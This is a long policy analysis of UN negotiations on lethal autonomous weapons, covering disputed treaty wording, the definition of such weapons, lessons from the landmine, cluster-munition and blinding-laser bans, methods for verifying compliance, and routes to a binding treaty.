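In the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complied with international law. On 1 September Human Rights Watch strongly recommended that "human" apply to both nouns. The adopted report appears to apply it only to "judgment". Both In den Bosch, in his summary, and Turkey, in recording its understanding of the text, used the phrase "control and human judgment".

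With that word order, a government could argue that only the judgement has to be human. Under this reading, an officer would exercise judgement when planning the mission, and software would control the weapon from then on. Russia's view that control need not be direct would fit it, as would India's view that decisions made during programming may be enough.

Turkey, which makes and exports armed drones, gave more detail, according to the UN transcript of 4 September. It does not accept that the phrase creates any standard beyond existing law, or that it requires "constant direct human control" in every phase of use. It also reads the clause on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions that a human has authorised in advance, "including for self-protection and navigation". Autonomous navigation is fairly harmless, but on Turkey's reading the clause would also allow an armed ground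 robot to shoot a soldier who aimed at it.

The clause is also weak because the word "material" can be ambiguous. In den Bosch chose it as the standard term for significant changes because he found "substantially" ambiguous. A drone that adds lorries to a list of tanks has clearly made a material change, but it is less clear whether a drone that finds no tanks and moves on to the next valley has made one.

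These doubts matter less if the specific measures are strong. A commander who must limit targets, time and area exercises a good deal of control, whatever the text calls it. This is why the ICRC cared more about keeping the detail of paragraph 36 than about its introductory phrase. In den Bosch's summary confirms that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, though not how strictly.

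### The definition in paragraph 25

All these rules apply only to weapons that meet the report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapons system in paragraph 25. It covers a set of weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and attack a target "without intervention" by a person "operating the system". The attack must be one that "results in loss of life".

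The chair's earlier wording referred to "functionally integrated technological components" and to a system that "can" perform the three tasks. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, quotes this wording in a 2026 working paper on target selection and examines the change to it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Functional integration meant that a component was part of the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the system, because the battery can fire without it.

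In den Bosch maintained that "operating together" has the same meaning and that delegations would all interpret it the same way. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together in a much looser arrangement, such as a network in which one sensor captures the data, a computer analyses it and a separate weapon strikes, with the roles changing from one attack to the next.

For example, a scout drone films a vehicle, a server at headquarters labels it a rocket launcher, and an attack drone hits it. An hour later a radar replaces the scout, and a gun replaces the attack drone. Under the new definition, each combination could be a different autonomous weapon, and nobody could list every possible combination in advance.

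The word "capable" widens the definition further. Sari argues that, read literally, the definition could include a sensor simply because the sensor may one day contribute to an autonomous attack. States party to Additional Protocol I might then have to review the sensor as a weapon under Article 36. It is unclear whether the delegations intended this.

Sari accepts that a wide definition is not necessarily a flaw. A narrow one would make it easy for a manufacturer to sell the drone, the camera and the recognition software separately and claim that none of them was an autonomous weapon. The burden of the wide definition falls mainly on reviewers. They could reduce it by reviewing, rather than every combination, the permitted ways of connecting a network and the limits on what anyone may add to it. Armies already have to do something similar for ordinary weapons that fire several kinds of ammunition.

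Before the group adopted paragraph 25, In den Bosch recorded several understandings of it, which are set out in the UN transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' intent or its main function. The group considered proposals based on purpose or function but did not adopt them. A drone with both a piloted and an autonomous mode therefore seems to meet the definition even if its owner only flies it manually. The European Defence Fund's test could give the opposite result for the same drone, because it bars only weapons without the possibility of human control.

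Software updates make capability hard to judge. A manufacturer could sell a drone without target-selection software, then send customers the software when a war began. The definition does not settle whether the drone is "capable" before they install it.

The definition excludes weapons whose targets people have chosen and weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that this means a group the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category, such as "tanks", within which the weapon selects what to hit. The Pentagon similarly classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

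This exception could become large. If an officer sees a column of 30 vehicles and sends a drone to hit any of them, the column is a specific group and the rules don't cover the drone. Whether the exception still applies is doubtful if the column splits up and refugees join the road. In Zaporizhzhia, Russia could argue that its operators had chosen the petrol station and that the tanks there formed the group. That argument would be weak if the operators had only told the drone to look for tanks on arrival, because "tanks at a petrol station" is then a category.

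### Doubts about "lethal" and "without intervention"

In den Bosch recorded that "capable of" also governs the reference to loss of life, so this part of the sentence includes a weapon that attacks radars or empty vehicles if it can kill. Lundgren and Wood object that this includes far too much. A system that shoots only at missiles can cause deaths when the debris falls on a town.

On the chair's reading, "lethal" excludes very little. But his explanation is a recorded understanding, and the phrase in the definition is "results in loss of life", not "could result in". A government could therefore argue that an anti-radar drone falls outside the rules. The December draft left less room for this argument because it stated that a weapon could meet the definition even if used only to damage objects or cause injury.

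The phrase "without intervention" is harder to apply, because a very small human contribution may take a weapon out of the definition. A Phalanx crew that watches the gun and does not stop it has not intervened, so the gun meets the definition. An operator who taps a screen to approve each target has intervened, even after looking at the target for only a second. If the weapon cannot fire without that tap, it is probably outside the rules altogether. Oddly, the rules could then apply to a gun that its crew supervises carefully but not to a drone whose operator approves targets carelessly.

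Networks add to the difficulty because the intervention has to come from a person "operating the system", and many people may help to operate a network. The pilot of the scout drone takes part without seeing the final target. If the pilot's role counted as intervention, an army could avoid the rules by having a person somewhere in the chain. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring that the person approve the particular target and have enough time and information to refuse.

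### The three example weapons

The table applies both texts to the Ukrainian drone with a VGI-9 module, the Phalanx gun and the Russian V2U. "Restricted" means an army may use the weapon within the limits. The V2U has three rows because the outcome under the ICRC proposal depends on what the V2U's software looks for.

| Weapon and target | ICRC proposal | September report |
|---|---|---|
| VGI-9 drone, target chosen by its pilot | Untouched | Untouched |
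| Phalanx, against missiles and military aircraft | Restricted | Restricted |
| V2U, searching for military tanks | Restricted, or banned if unpredictable | Restricted |
| V2U, searching for fuel tanks at a petrol station | Banned | Restricted |
| V2U, searching for people | Banned | Restricted |

Neither text covers the VGI-9 drone, because its pilot selects the target. The Phalanx would need few changes, if any, because its targets are military by nature and its crew can switch it off. The Dutch peace organisation PAX (2023) gives similar reasons why older defensive systems cause less concern. Their users are nearby and can see when the situation changes, and their simple target profiles make it easier to understand what will trigger them.

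The September report and the ICRC proposal differ most over the V2U's use against people and civilian objects. The September report does not make either use lawful, because humanitarian law still applies to every attack, but it would let Russia keep the weapon and argue about the legality of each strike. Under the ICRC proposal, evidence that the software was looking for people or civilian objects would be enough to show a violation. The two texts differ less over its use against military tanks. Because nobody can call a V2U back, Russia would have to show that the weapon disables itself in time and that its operators can anticipate what it will do.

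### Wording and weapons

Some of these disputes are mainly about drafting. The reference to technology that in den Bosch deleted would not change which weapons any army could have. Lawyers could also resolve much of Sari's objection by restoring "functionally integrated" or by explaining how reviews should treat a network.

The argument over "shall", "must" and "should" is about legal force. Turkey accepted "must" only on the understanding that it reflects duties each state already has, and France reminded the group on 3 September that the text was not a treaty. Better drafting cannot settle the argument while governments disagree about whether the new instrument should bind them.

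Other disputes concern weapons that states have or want. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would prohibit a use that Russia's V2U may already have and that other armies could want against infantry. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would protect civilians most in towns, but it would also prevent autonomous attacks on the civilian cars, buildings and fuel stores that armies use there. Requirements to explain and trace a weapon's choices could rule out some machine-learning software, or at least make it more expensive.

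The United States described its remaining concerns on 3 September as "a technical exercise" in stating the law correctly. That may be fair for some paragraphs, but a correction that removes the duty to make weapons traceable is more than technical, because armies may then keep weapons that leave no record. Turkey was more direct about its interests, placing on record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and industry or require states to share source code or training data.

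The dispute over human control is about both wording and substance. Governments could quickly agree on the order of the words, but they would still disagree about whether a drone may choose a human target hours after anyone last made a decision about it.

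## Whether states would keep to a treaty

No treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet, so evidence on whether states would comply with one has to come from treaties on other weapons. The closest are the bans on anti-personnel landmines, from 1997, and on cluster munitions, from 2008. Landmines, like autonomous weapons, strike without a person choosing the victim, and willing states adopted both bans without the United States, Russia and China.

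### What the bans on landmines and cluster munitions changed

The landmine treaty, often called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits its members from using, producing, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines. It has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), from a research project run by campaigners against these weapons, reports that 94 states have destroyed more than 55 million mines between them. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying their stocks, in 2008 and 2010 respectively, and still held mines in 2025.

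Members must also clear the mines already in their soil. Deminers destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines worldwide in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). A treaty on autonomous weapons could not copy this part of the success, since drones rarely lie in a field for decades as mines do.

Casualty totals are a poor test of whether members comply with the mine ban treaty, because they depend mostly on where wars are happening and who is fighting them. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and unexploded ordnance fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, but rose again as new wars began. The total was 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, a five-year high. Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 total. Improvised mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type, and armed groups, which cannot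 join the treaty, lay many of them.

Members have kept to the cluster munitions treaty more closely. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area, and many of these do not explode until someone finds them. The treaty has 112 members. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), 42 of them have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million smaller bombs. Researchers have confirmed no case of a member using, making or transferring the weapons after it joined.

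Cluster munitions still killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest totals since records began. The highest was 1,172, in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026). At least 927 of the 2025 casualties were in Ukraine, where both armies use the weapons and neither government has joined the treaty banning them.

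These records would exaggerate the treaties' effect if the states that joined had no use for the weapons anyway. That is true of many members, but not of Britain. British forces fired cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, and Britain signed the ban in 2008 and destroyed its stock. The treaty probably changed what the British army could do in its next war. But Britain has not since fought an enemy of similar strength, so nobody knows whether it would keep to the ban in such a war.

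### Restraint by states outside the treaties

Supporters argue that the stigma these treaties attach to a weapon also restrains countries that never join. The United States is the main example. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that it used anti-personnel mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones and exported none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

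The treaty cannot be the only cause of American policy on antipersonnel mines. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, and President Bill Clinton was an early supporter of a ban. The public campaign against mines probably influenced both American policy and the treaty.

This restraint was a policy, and a single memo ended it on 2 December 2025. In the US Department of War's *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on using mines and let senior commanders decide when and where to lay them. But the memo also requires American forces to keep obeying the CCW's amended mines protocol, which includes rules on self-destruction. The administration therefore dropped its voluntary limits but kept the ones it had accepted by treaty. This is useful evidence for binding rules, though American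 mines already met the protocol's standards, so keeping to them required little change from the Pentagon.

The pattern for cluster munitions is similar. The United States has not used them in its own operations since 2009, and Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) credits the stigma for this. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign for the ban, so it has an interest in this explanation. Whatever the cause, the restraint is weakening. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but production has resumed under a three-year American contract. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) also reports that the United States and Turkey plan to send them to Ukraine.

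Twenty states outside the cluster munitions treaty have voted every year since 2021 for the annual UN resolution supporting it, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), but such votes require nothing of them. Russia, Iran, Myanmar and Thailand have all used cluster munitions recently. If stigma restrains states outside the treaty at all, it seems to restrain governments that care what the treaty's members think, and it seems to work less well once those governments expect to need the weapon.

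### The withdrawals near Russia

Between March 2025 and February 2026, five states that border Russia and belong to both the EU and NATO left the Mine Ban Treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, or both.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
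| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. It argued that it needed every means of deterrence because Russia uses these weapons, according to NV's *Vilnius exits cluster munitions treaty, citing Russian threat* (2025). Its defence minister, Dovile Sakaliene, called the decision a "strategic message that we are prepared to use absolutely everything", according to AFP's *Lithuania quits treaty banning cluster bombs despite outrage* (2025).

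The governments gave similar reasons for leaving the landmine treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, conceded that his country faced no immediate military threat, but pointed to its long border with Russia, which is not party to the treaty, and to the way Russia wages war (*Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*). Finland will keep its mines in storage in peacetime. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours (Reuters, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026)).

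All five countries knew when they joined the landmine treaty, between 2003 and 2012, that Russia had never belonged to it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed their estimate of the danger. In the pact model, the chance of war went up, while the share of that risk from outside the treaty stayed the same. A rule that binds only one side can evidently last for years while its members feel safe, and then lose those most likely to need the weapon. Norway has stayed in even though it also borders Russia, but its border is much shorter than Finland's.

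The five states left openly and served out the six months' notice instead of building up secret stocks, which suggests that they took the duty seriously while it bound them. At their meeting in December 2025 the remaining members expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this was too weak.

Ukraine's case is worse for treaty supporters. Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty, which does not let a country leave during a war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow this either. Researchers for the Monitor found that Ukraine has been using anti-personnel mines, as Russia has on a much larger scale. Ukraine broke the ban while fighting for survival against a non-member, and the other members could do little except disapprove.

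The CCW has a similar exit rule. A state can leave a protocol with a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. This stops a government from abandoning a ban mid-war, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early or never join. Limits on the use of autonomous weapons under a CCW protocol would create less pressure to leave or stay out, because they would not apply against an enemy outside the protocol. A ban on developing the weapons would put members in the same position as Finland and Poland.

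Rearming would also be faster with autonomous weapons than with mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines again, which takes factories and time. An army that already had drones with cameras and onboard computers might need only new software and some training. Joining a treaty would therefore be less risky, since a member could rearm quickly if the danger grew. But its rivals could do the same, so each member would gain less security from the others' promises.

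### The ban on blinding lasers

The ICRC prefers the precedent of blinding lasers. In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol that prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all joined it.

States agreed to a protocol banning blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, although prototypes existed. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable model for sale, and the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser. No army has since made blinding lasers a regular weapon, even though the protocol provides for no inspections. Evidently, states can keep to a rule without inspections if they have little to gain from breaking it.

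Armies gave up very little under the protocol on blinding laser weapons, since they had other ways to stop a soldier. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, and an accidental injury to someone's eyes does not break the rule.

Autonomous weapons as a whole differ from blinding lasers in these respects. Armies and navies already use them, and no substitute fully matches a drone that can keep searching for targets despite jamming.

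Autonomous weapons designed to target people are a closer match to blinding lasers. No use of them had been confirmed as of August 2026, so a ban might still come before wide use, as the laser protocol did. But a blinding laser is a separate device that an army has to order and build, whereas a drone that hunts tanks may need only a different target profile to hunt soldiers. Both armies in Ukraine would have an obvious use for such a drone, because small groups of infantry move there under constant drone surveillance. States would therefore give up much more by accepting a ban on these weapons than they did by accepting the laser protocol.

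### Why identical drones can differ in legality

A state that has joined the landmine treaty breaks it by laying an anti-personnel mine, and an investigator who digs up the mine can usually identify it. A breach of a rule on autonomous weapons may leave no such trace, because autonomy can be a setting on the weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition may switch between a mode in which a human authorises the attack and one in which the AI carries it out, depending on the mission.

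Suppose a treaty required a person to approve every attack on a human being. Two drones have the same camera, computer and recognition software. When the first finds a soldier, it sends a picture to its operator and waits for approval. A technician has switched off this step in the second, so it attacks at once. Only the second drone is illegal, and the technician could make it legal again in a minute. An inspector who examined both in a warehouse would therefore learn only how they were set at the time, not how they would be set in combat.

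Inspectors can sometimes tell from a drone's hardware that it attacks without an operator's approval. The V2U, for example, has no radio link, so it cannot wait for approval. But a radio does not prove that an operator approves each attack, since the drone can still attack without using it. Once inspectors started to look for radios, any state that wanted to cheat could fit one.

Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with the neutron test that inspectors used to enforce the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, and the test could tell them apart. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement and check it against an agreed standard. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal structure. Fujimoto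 and Benz judge that it cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept.

That makes it much harder to check what a weapon might do, but some rules concern simpler facts. An inspector can check whether a drone shuts itself down after 20 minutes by switching it on and timing it.

### Attack logs and shared legal reviews

One remedy is to make armies log each attack. The log would record when the operator activated the weapon, which targets, area and time limit the operator set, what the sensors detected and whether anyone approved the strike. Investigators could then see whether a drone had been in the wrong mode or had kept searching past its time limit.

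A drone that destroys itself also destroys any log it carries, so it would have to transmit the log first. A jammed drone could not do this, and the V2U has no means of doing it. The launch equipment could at least store the settings the operator chose. This record would reveal an illegal instruction, but not a mistake the drone made later.

The army also controls its own logs and could alter them. Cryptography offers a partial solution that does not require an army to publish military secrets:

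- After an attack, a program turns the log into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed even one character.
- The army immediately deposits the code with a neutral body and keeps the log itself secret.
- If someone later questions the attack, the army shows the log to investigators, who compute the code again and compare the two.

A mismatch would show that somebody had changed the log after depositing the code, but the check would not detect false or missing entries. If an officer recorded an approval that never happened, the code would still match, and an attack that nobody logged would have no code to check.

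If the logs were complete, investigators could check a random sample of attacks. With a sample of 50, they would have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one violation if 5 per cent of the army's attacks broke the rules, and about a 40 per cent chance if only 1 per cent did. Sampling would therefore be fairly good at exposing an army that ignored the rules as a matter of policy, but much worse at finding occasional lapses. However, an army with such a policy would be unlikely to hand over complete logs, and few armies would let a rival read any of their logs during a war.

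Another proposal is for states to share the legal reviews they conduct before adopting a weapon. A review could reveal how a government interprets its duties, which targets it expects the weapon to attack and where it tested the weapon. The test locations matter because AI often fails outside familiar conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe, which may perform badly in the tropics. If a state shared a review with only European tests and then sent the weapon to a desert, other governments would have a specific reason to ask whether its commanders could anticipate the weapon's effects.

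Shared legal reviews would not uncover a secret weapon, or a secret mode in a declared one. They can also go out of date when a software update changes a weapon's behaviour. And governments have a legitimate reason to withhold them, because an enemy who learns what a drone fails to recognise also learns how to hide from it. Allies might exchange full reviews, but rivals would probably exchange summaries at most.

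### Inspections and investigations

Inspectors could visit manufacturers, examine designs and watch tests. They could check that a weapon stops when its operator orders it to, stays inside its area and ignores dummies shaped like people. If it attacked a dummy without approval, that would prove it can act autonomously. But it could wait for approval in a hundred tests and still have that ability, because the manufacturer might have hidden an autonomous mode that only a certain code unlocks.

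Engineers could make the inspectors' work easier by separating the program that fires from the one that recognises targets. The firing program can be small and simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it never fires without an approval code. They cannot prove in the same way that a neural network will recognise a soldier who is surrendering. Inspectors would also need to know that the drones at the front ran the program they had examined, which would require access to deployed weapons, or at least to a random selection from the depots.

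A physical safeguard would be harder to reverse. A manufacturer could build the drone so that its warhead cannot arm until a separate circuit receives a signal from the operator. Inspectors could find this circuit by opening the drone, much as they could tell the missiles apart by their neutrons. Removing it from thousands of drones would take time and might attract attention. Although this design is the easiest to check, it is also one of the least attractive to an army at war, because the drone is useless once jamming blocks the signal, and that is when armies most want autonomy.

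Factory certification can also fail because a system's performance declines after it enters service, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues call "post-deployment drift". A drone could legitimately pass every test but become less reliable a year later because the enemy had changed its vehicles and camouflage. Inspectors would have to repeat their checks, and states would have to grant them access each time.

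The last remedy is to investigate after an attack. Investigators can examine a wreck on the victim's territory without the attacker's permission, and those who studied the drones in Zaporizhzhia learned a good deal without Russia's help. But their work was easier because the drones had no radio. If a drone with both autonomous and remote-controlled modes had hit the same petrol station, the wreck might not have shown which mode was active, particularly if the explosion had destroyed the memory or the manufacturer had encrypted it.

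Such evidence also usually comes from one side in the war. A treaty could give a neutral team the right to collect wrecks and keep custody of them, so outsiders could trust the findings. The team would arrive only after people had died, and it could identify a violation more easily than prevent one.

The methods are more useful in combination. If a wreck's serial number matched no entry in the attacker's logs, investigators would know that the logs were incomplete, even if they could not tell which mode the drone had been in. If a wreck contained different software from the version inspectors had approved, they would know that somebody had changed it. These checks would not work against a state that refused to keep logs or admit inspectors, so monitoring a country like Russia would depend mainly on wrecks and intercepted signals.

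### What inspections achieved for chemical weapons

The ban on chemical weapons is the best test of whether inspections make states comply with a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 members, governments declare their stockpiles and relevant factories to an organisation in The Hague. Its inspectors visit the sites, take samples and compare the chemicals that enter and leave. They watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

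The landmine treaty relies mostly on its members to report on their own compliance once a year. Members can send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, but in the treaty's first 25 years they never did. Landmine Monitor, which is run by campaigners, does much of the checking, using media reports, photographs and interviews.

Inspectors could not prevent Syria from violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and in later years attacked its own towns with sarin and chlorine. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons established that Syria's air force was responsible, and the members eventually suspended some of the country's rights. The Syrian government could no longer credibly deny the attacks, but it suffered few other consequences, largely because Russia protected it. No member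 has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of a suspect site.

Nobody has confirmed a violation of the main prohibitions by a member of the cluster munitions treaty, although it has no inspectors. Comparing it with the chemical weapons treaty is a little unfair, because the chemical treaty includes nearly every country, even governments that would not have joined a treaty with fewer members. Still, the comparison suggests that compliance depends more on how badly a government wants the weapon than on whether anyone is checking. Inspections matter most between rivals who would both prefer to give up a weapon but fear that the other has hidden some. Even then, inspections cannot keep a treaty in force. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads and provided for inspections, expired in February 2026.

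The methods used to inspect chemical weapons would not transfer easily to autonomous weapons. Like image recognition, chemicals have civilian uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous substances and the quantities that members must declare. A government needs tonnes of ingredients to build a useful chemical arsenal, and a laboratory can identify them from a sample. Quantity matters little with software, because an army with one copy of a target profile can load it onto 10,000 drones.

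### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Treaty advocates can fairly claim that treaties lead governments to destroy weapons, and that binding limits can outlast a change of administration. Sceptics can point to Ukraine and its neighbours, which gave up on a ban when they feared or fought an invasion. These findings are compatible, because most of the advocates' evidence comes from states at peace. Neither side has an example of Russia, China or the United States keeping to a ban on a weapon it considered important for winning a war.

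An experiment could settle part of the argument about whether compliance can be checked. Several governments could build pairs of identical drones and have one team hide an illegal mode in some of them, while another team tried to find it using logs, tests and access to the design. Britain and Norway rehearsed inspections of nuclear disarmament similarly in the late 2000s, using a mock warhead. If the inspectors found most of the hidden modes, a ban on certain capabilities would look enforceable between states that admitted inspectors. If they found few, negotiators would do better to focus on rules that leave physical evidence, such as a ban on drones with no communication link.

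The military value of the weapons matters even more, and the war in Ukraine may show how great it is. If drones that choose their own targets add little to piloted ones with target locks or fibre-optic cables, armies could give up the autonomous ones almost as easily as they gave up blinding lasers. If autonomous drones win battles that piloted ones would lose, the frontline states would probably withdraw from a ban on them, as five of those states have withdrawn from the ban on mines.

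## Routes to a binding treaty

Governments could adopt a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by adding a protocol to the CCW, negotiating at a conference called by the UN General Assembly, or writing a stand-alone treaty among willing states. The CCW includes the main military powers but gives each of them a veto. The other routes avoid the veto, but those powers may not join.

All three routes have produced treaties. In the table, "launch" means the start of expert talks for the two CCW protocols and, for the other treaties, the resolution or conference that made a treaty the goal.

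| Treaty | Route | Launch | Adoption | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | CCW | Early 1994 | October 1995 | July 1998 |
| Explosive remnants of war | CCW | December 2001 | November 2003 | November 2006 |
| Arms trade | General Assembly | December 2006 | April 2013 | December 2014 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | General Assembly | December 2016 | July 2017 | January 2021 |
| Landmines | Stand-alone | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 |
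| Cluster munitions | Stand-alone | February 2007 | May 2008 | August 2010 |

Despite the veto, the CCW works quickly when no major power objects strongly. Both protocols took less than two years, while the Arms Trade Treaty, which states adopted by vote, took more than six.

### A protocol to the CCW

The expert group has a mandate to draft an instrument, though not necessarily a binding one. If the group recommends a protocol in 2028, the parties could adopt it at that year's annual meeting, as they did in 2003 with the protocol on explosive remnants of war. A protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it. The two protocols in the table took effect about three years after adoption, so one adopted in late 2028 might bind its first members in about 2031.

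A single government can block the agenda, the draft, the recommendation to make it binding, or its adoption. Russia has often blocked the agenda and the rules of procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia would confirm the rules for that year's annual meeting only if the other parties restricted observers. The parties met informally instead. Two years later, much the same dispute disrupted the review conference.

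Treaty supporters could also veto a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons if they thought it too weak, as happened with cluster munitions in 2011. That year the United States led an effort to adopt a protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep using many others for years. About 50 governments, most of which had already accepted a full ban in a separate treaty, refused to endorse weaker rules, and the talks ended without agreement.

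Article 8 of the convention provides a way around one of these vetoes. Any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference on it. By Stop Killer Robots' count, a majority already supports negotiations. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus, so the majority could not adopt it over other states' objections.

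A state that lets a protocol pass doesn't have to join it. Israel, for example, has never accepted the 2003 protocol. A CCW protocol would probably attract most of the states that want a treaty, but its restrictions would have to be mild enough for the United States and Russia to let it pass. Either country could still decline to join.

### A conference called by the General Assembly

Any UN member can propose a General Assembly resolution to convene a treaty conference. The First Committee votes on it, then the full Assembly, and the resolution sets when the conference meets and how it makes decisions. Governments can choose to decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, not counting abstentions. Every UN member may take part, including those outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the Assembly's consultations in New York partly because states could discuss ethics and human rights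 there "in a forum that cannot be stymied by abuse of consensus".

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, came to a vote only after consensus had failed twice. Britain and six other states sponsored the first resolution in 2006, and only the United States voted against it. The Obama administration changed the American position in 2009 but insisted that the conference decide by consensus. The first conference, in July 2012, ended without a treaty after the United States asked for more time. At the second, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the last day.

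Supporters had prepared for this. The resolution that convened the second conference also kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda and required the conference president to report back. Kenya and other supporters took the unchanged text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

The Assembly can also adopt a text that has been blocked in another forum. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. Australia then submitted the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. If one or two states blocked a finished CCW draft in 2028, supporters could try the same thing.

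But the United States wanted both of those treaties adopted, and the states blocking them were less powerful. The nuclear ban treaty is a closer match for autonomous weapons because the main nuclear powers opposed it. In 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to start negotiations, with 13 abstentions. The United States had urged its NATO allies to vote no, and nearly all did. After about four weeks of meetings in 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty and only the Netherlands voted against it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined.

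Votes in the General Assembly are a poor guide to how many states will join a treaty, because voting for one commits a state to much less than ratifying it. The Arms Trade Treaty has a little under 120 members, and the nuclear ban treaty has about 75. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably attract most of Latin America and many African and Pacific states. The main uncertainty is whether European members of NATO would join. Most of them joined the landmine ban, but none joined the nuclear ban.

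This route could fail early if the Assembly again accepted a consensus rule to secure American participation. It could also fail if support fell once a resolution called explicitly for a binding treaty outside the CCW. If the Assembly passed such a mandate in December 2027, negotiations would produce a text by mid-2028 at the pace of the nuclear ban, or in 2034 at the pace of the Arms Trade Treaty.

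### A stand-alone treaty

A stand-alone treaty needs a government willing to host and pay for the talks. In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October Canada invited about 50 sympathetic governments to Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return within 14 months to sign a ban. Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty.

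Governments had to endorse the aim of banning anti-personnel mines before they could take full part in the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined late and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the 122 states that signed the treaty that December.

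Norway copied the method after the CCW parties failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions in November 2006. Three months later, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. Two days before the final conference in Dublin ended, Britain gave up its demand to keep some of its cluster munitions, which made it easier for other American allies to agree.

Organisers of such a process still have to make concessions to the armies they hope to include. The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is heavy enough, detects and attacks a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. The exemption covers the German SMArt 155 artillery shell. Negotiators of a stand-alone treaty on autonomous weapons would face similar demands from some of the same governments.

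The seven states that proposed a one-year CCW negotiation would be natural organisers of a stand-alone process, but some of them might not join the resulting treaty. Brazil, one of the seven, has its own arms industry and has never joined the cluster munitions treaty. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states are unlikely to join after leaving the landmine treaty. A stand-alone process also needs campaigners to press governments and supply expertise. Stop Killer Robots has more than 270 member organisations, according to Inter Press Service's *‘Enabling Machines to Make Life and Death Decisions Is Morally Unjustifiable’* (2025).

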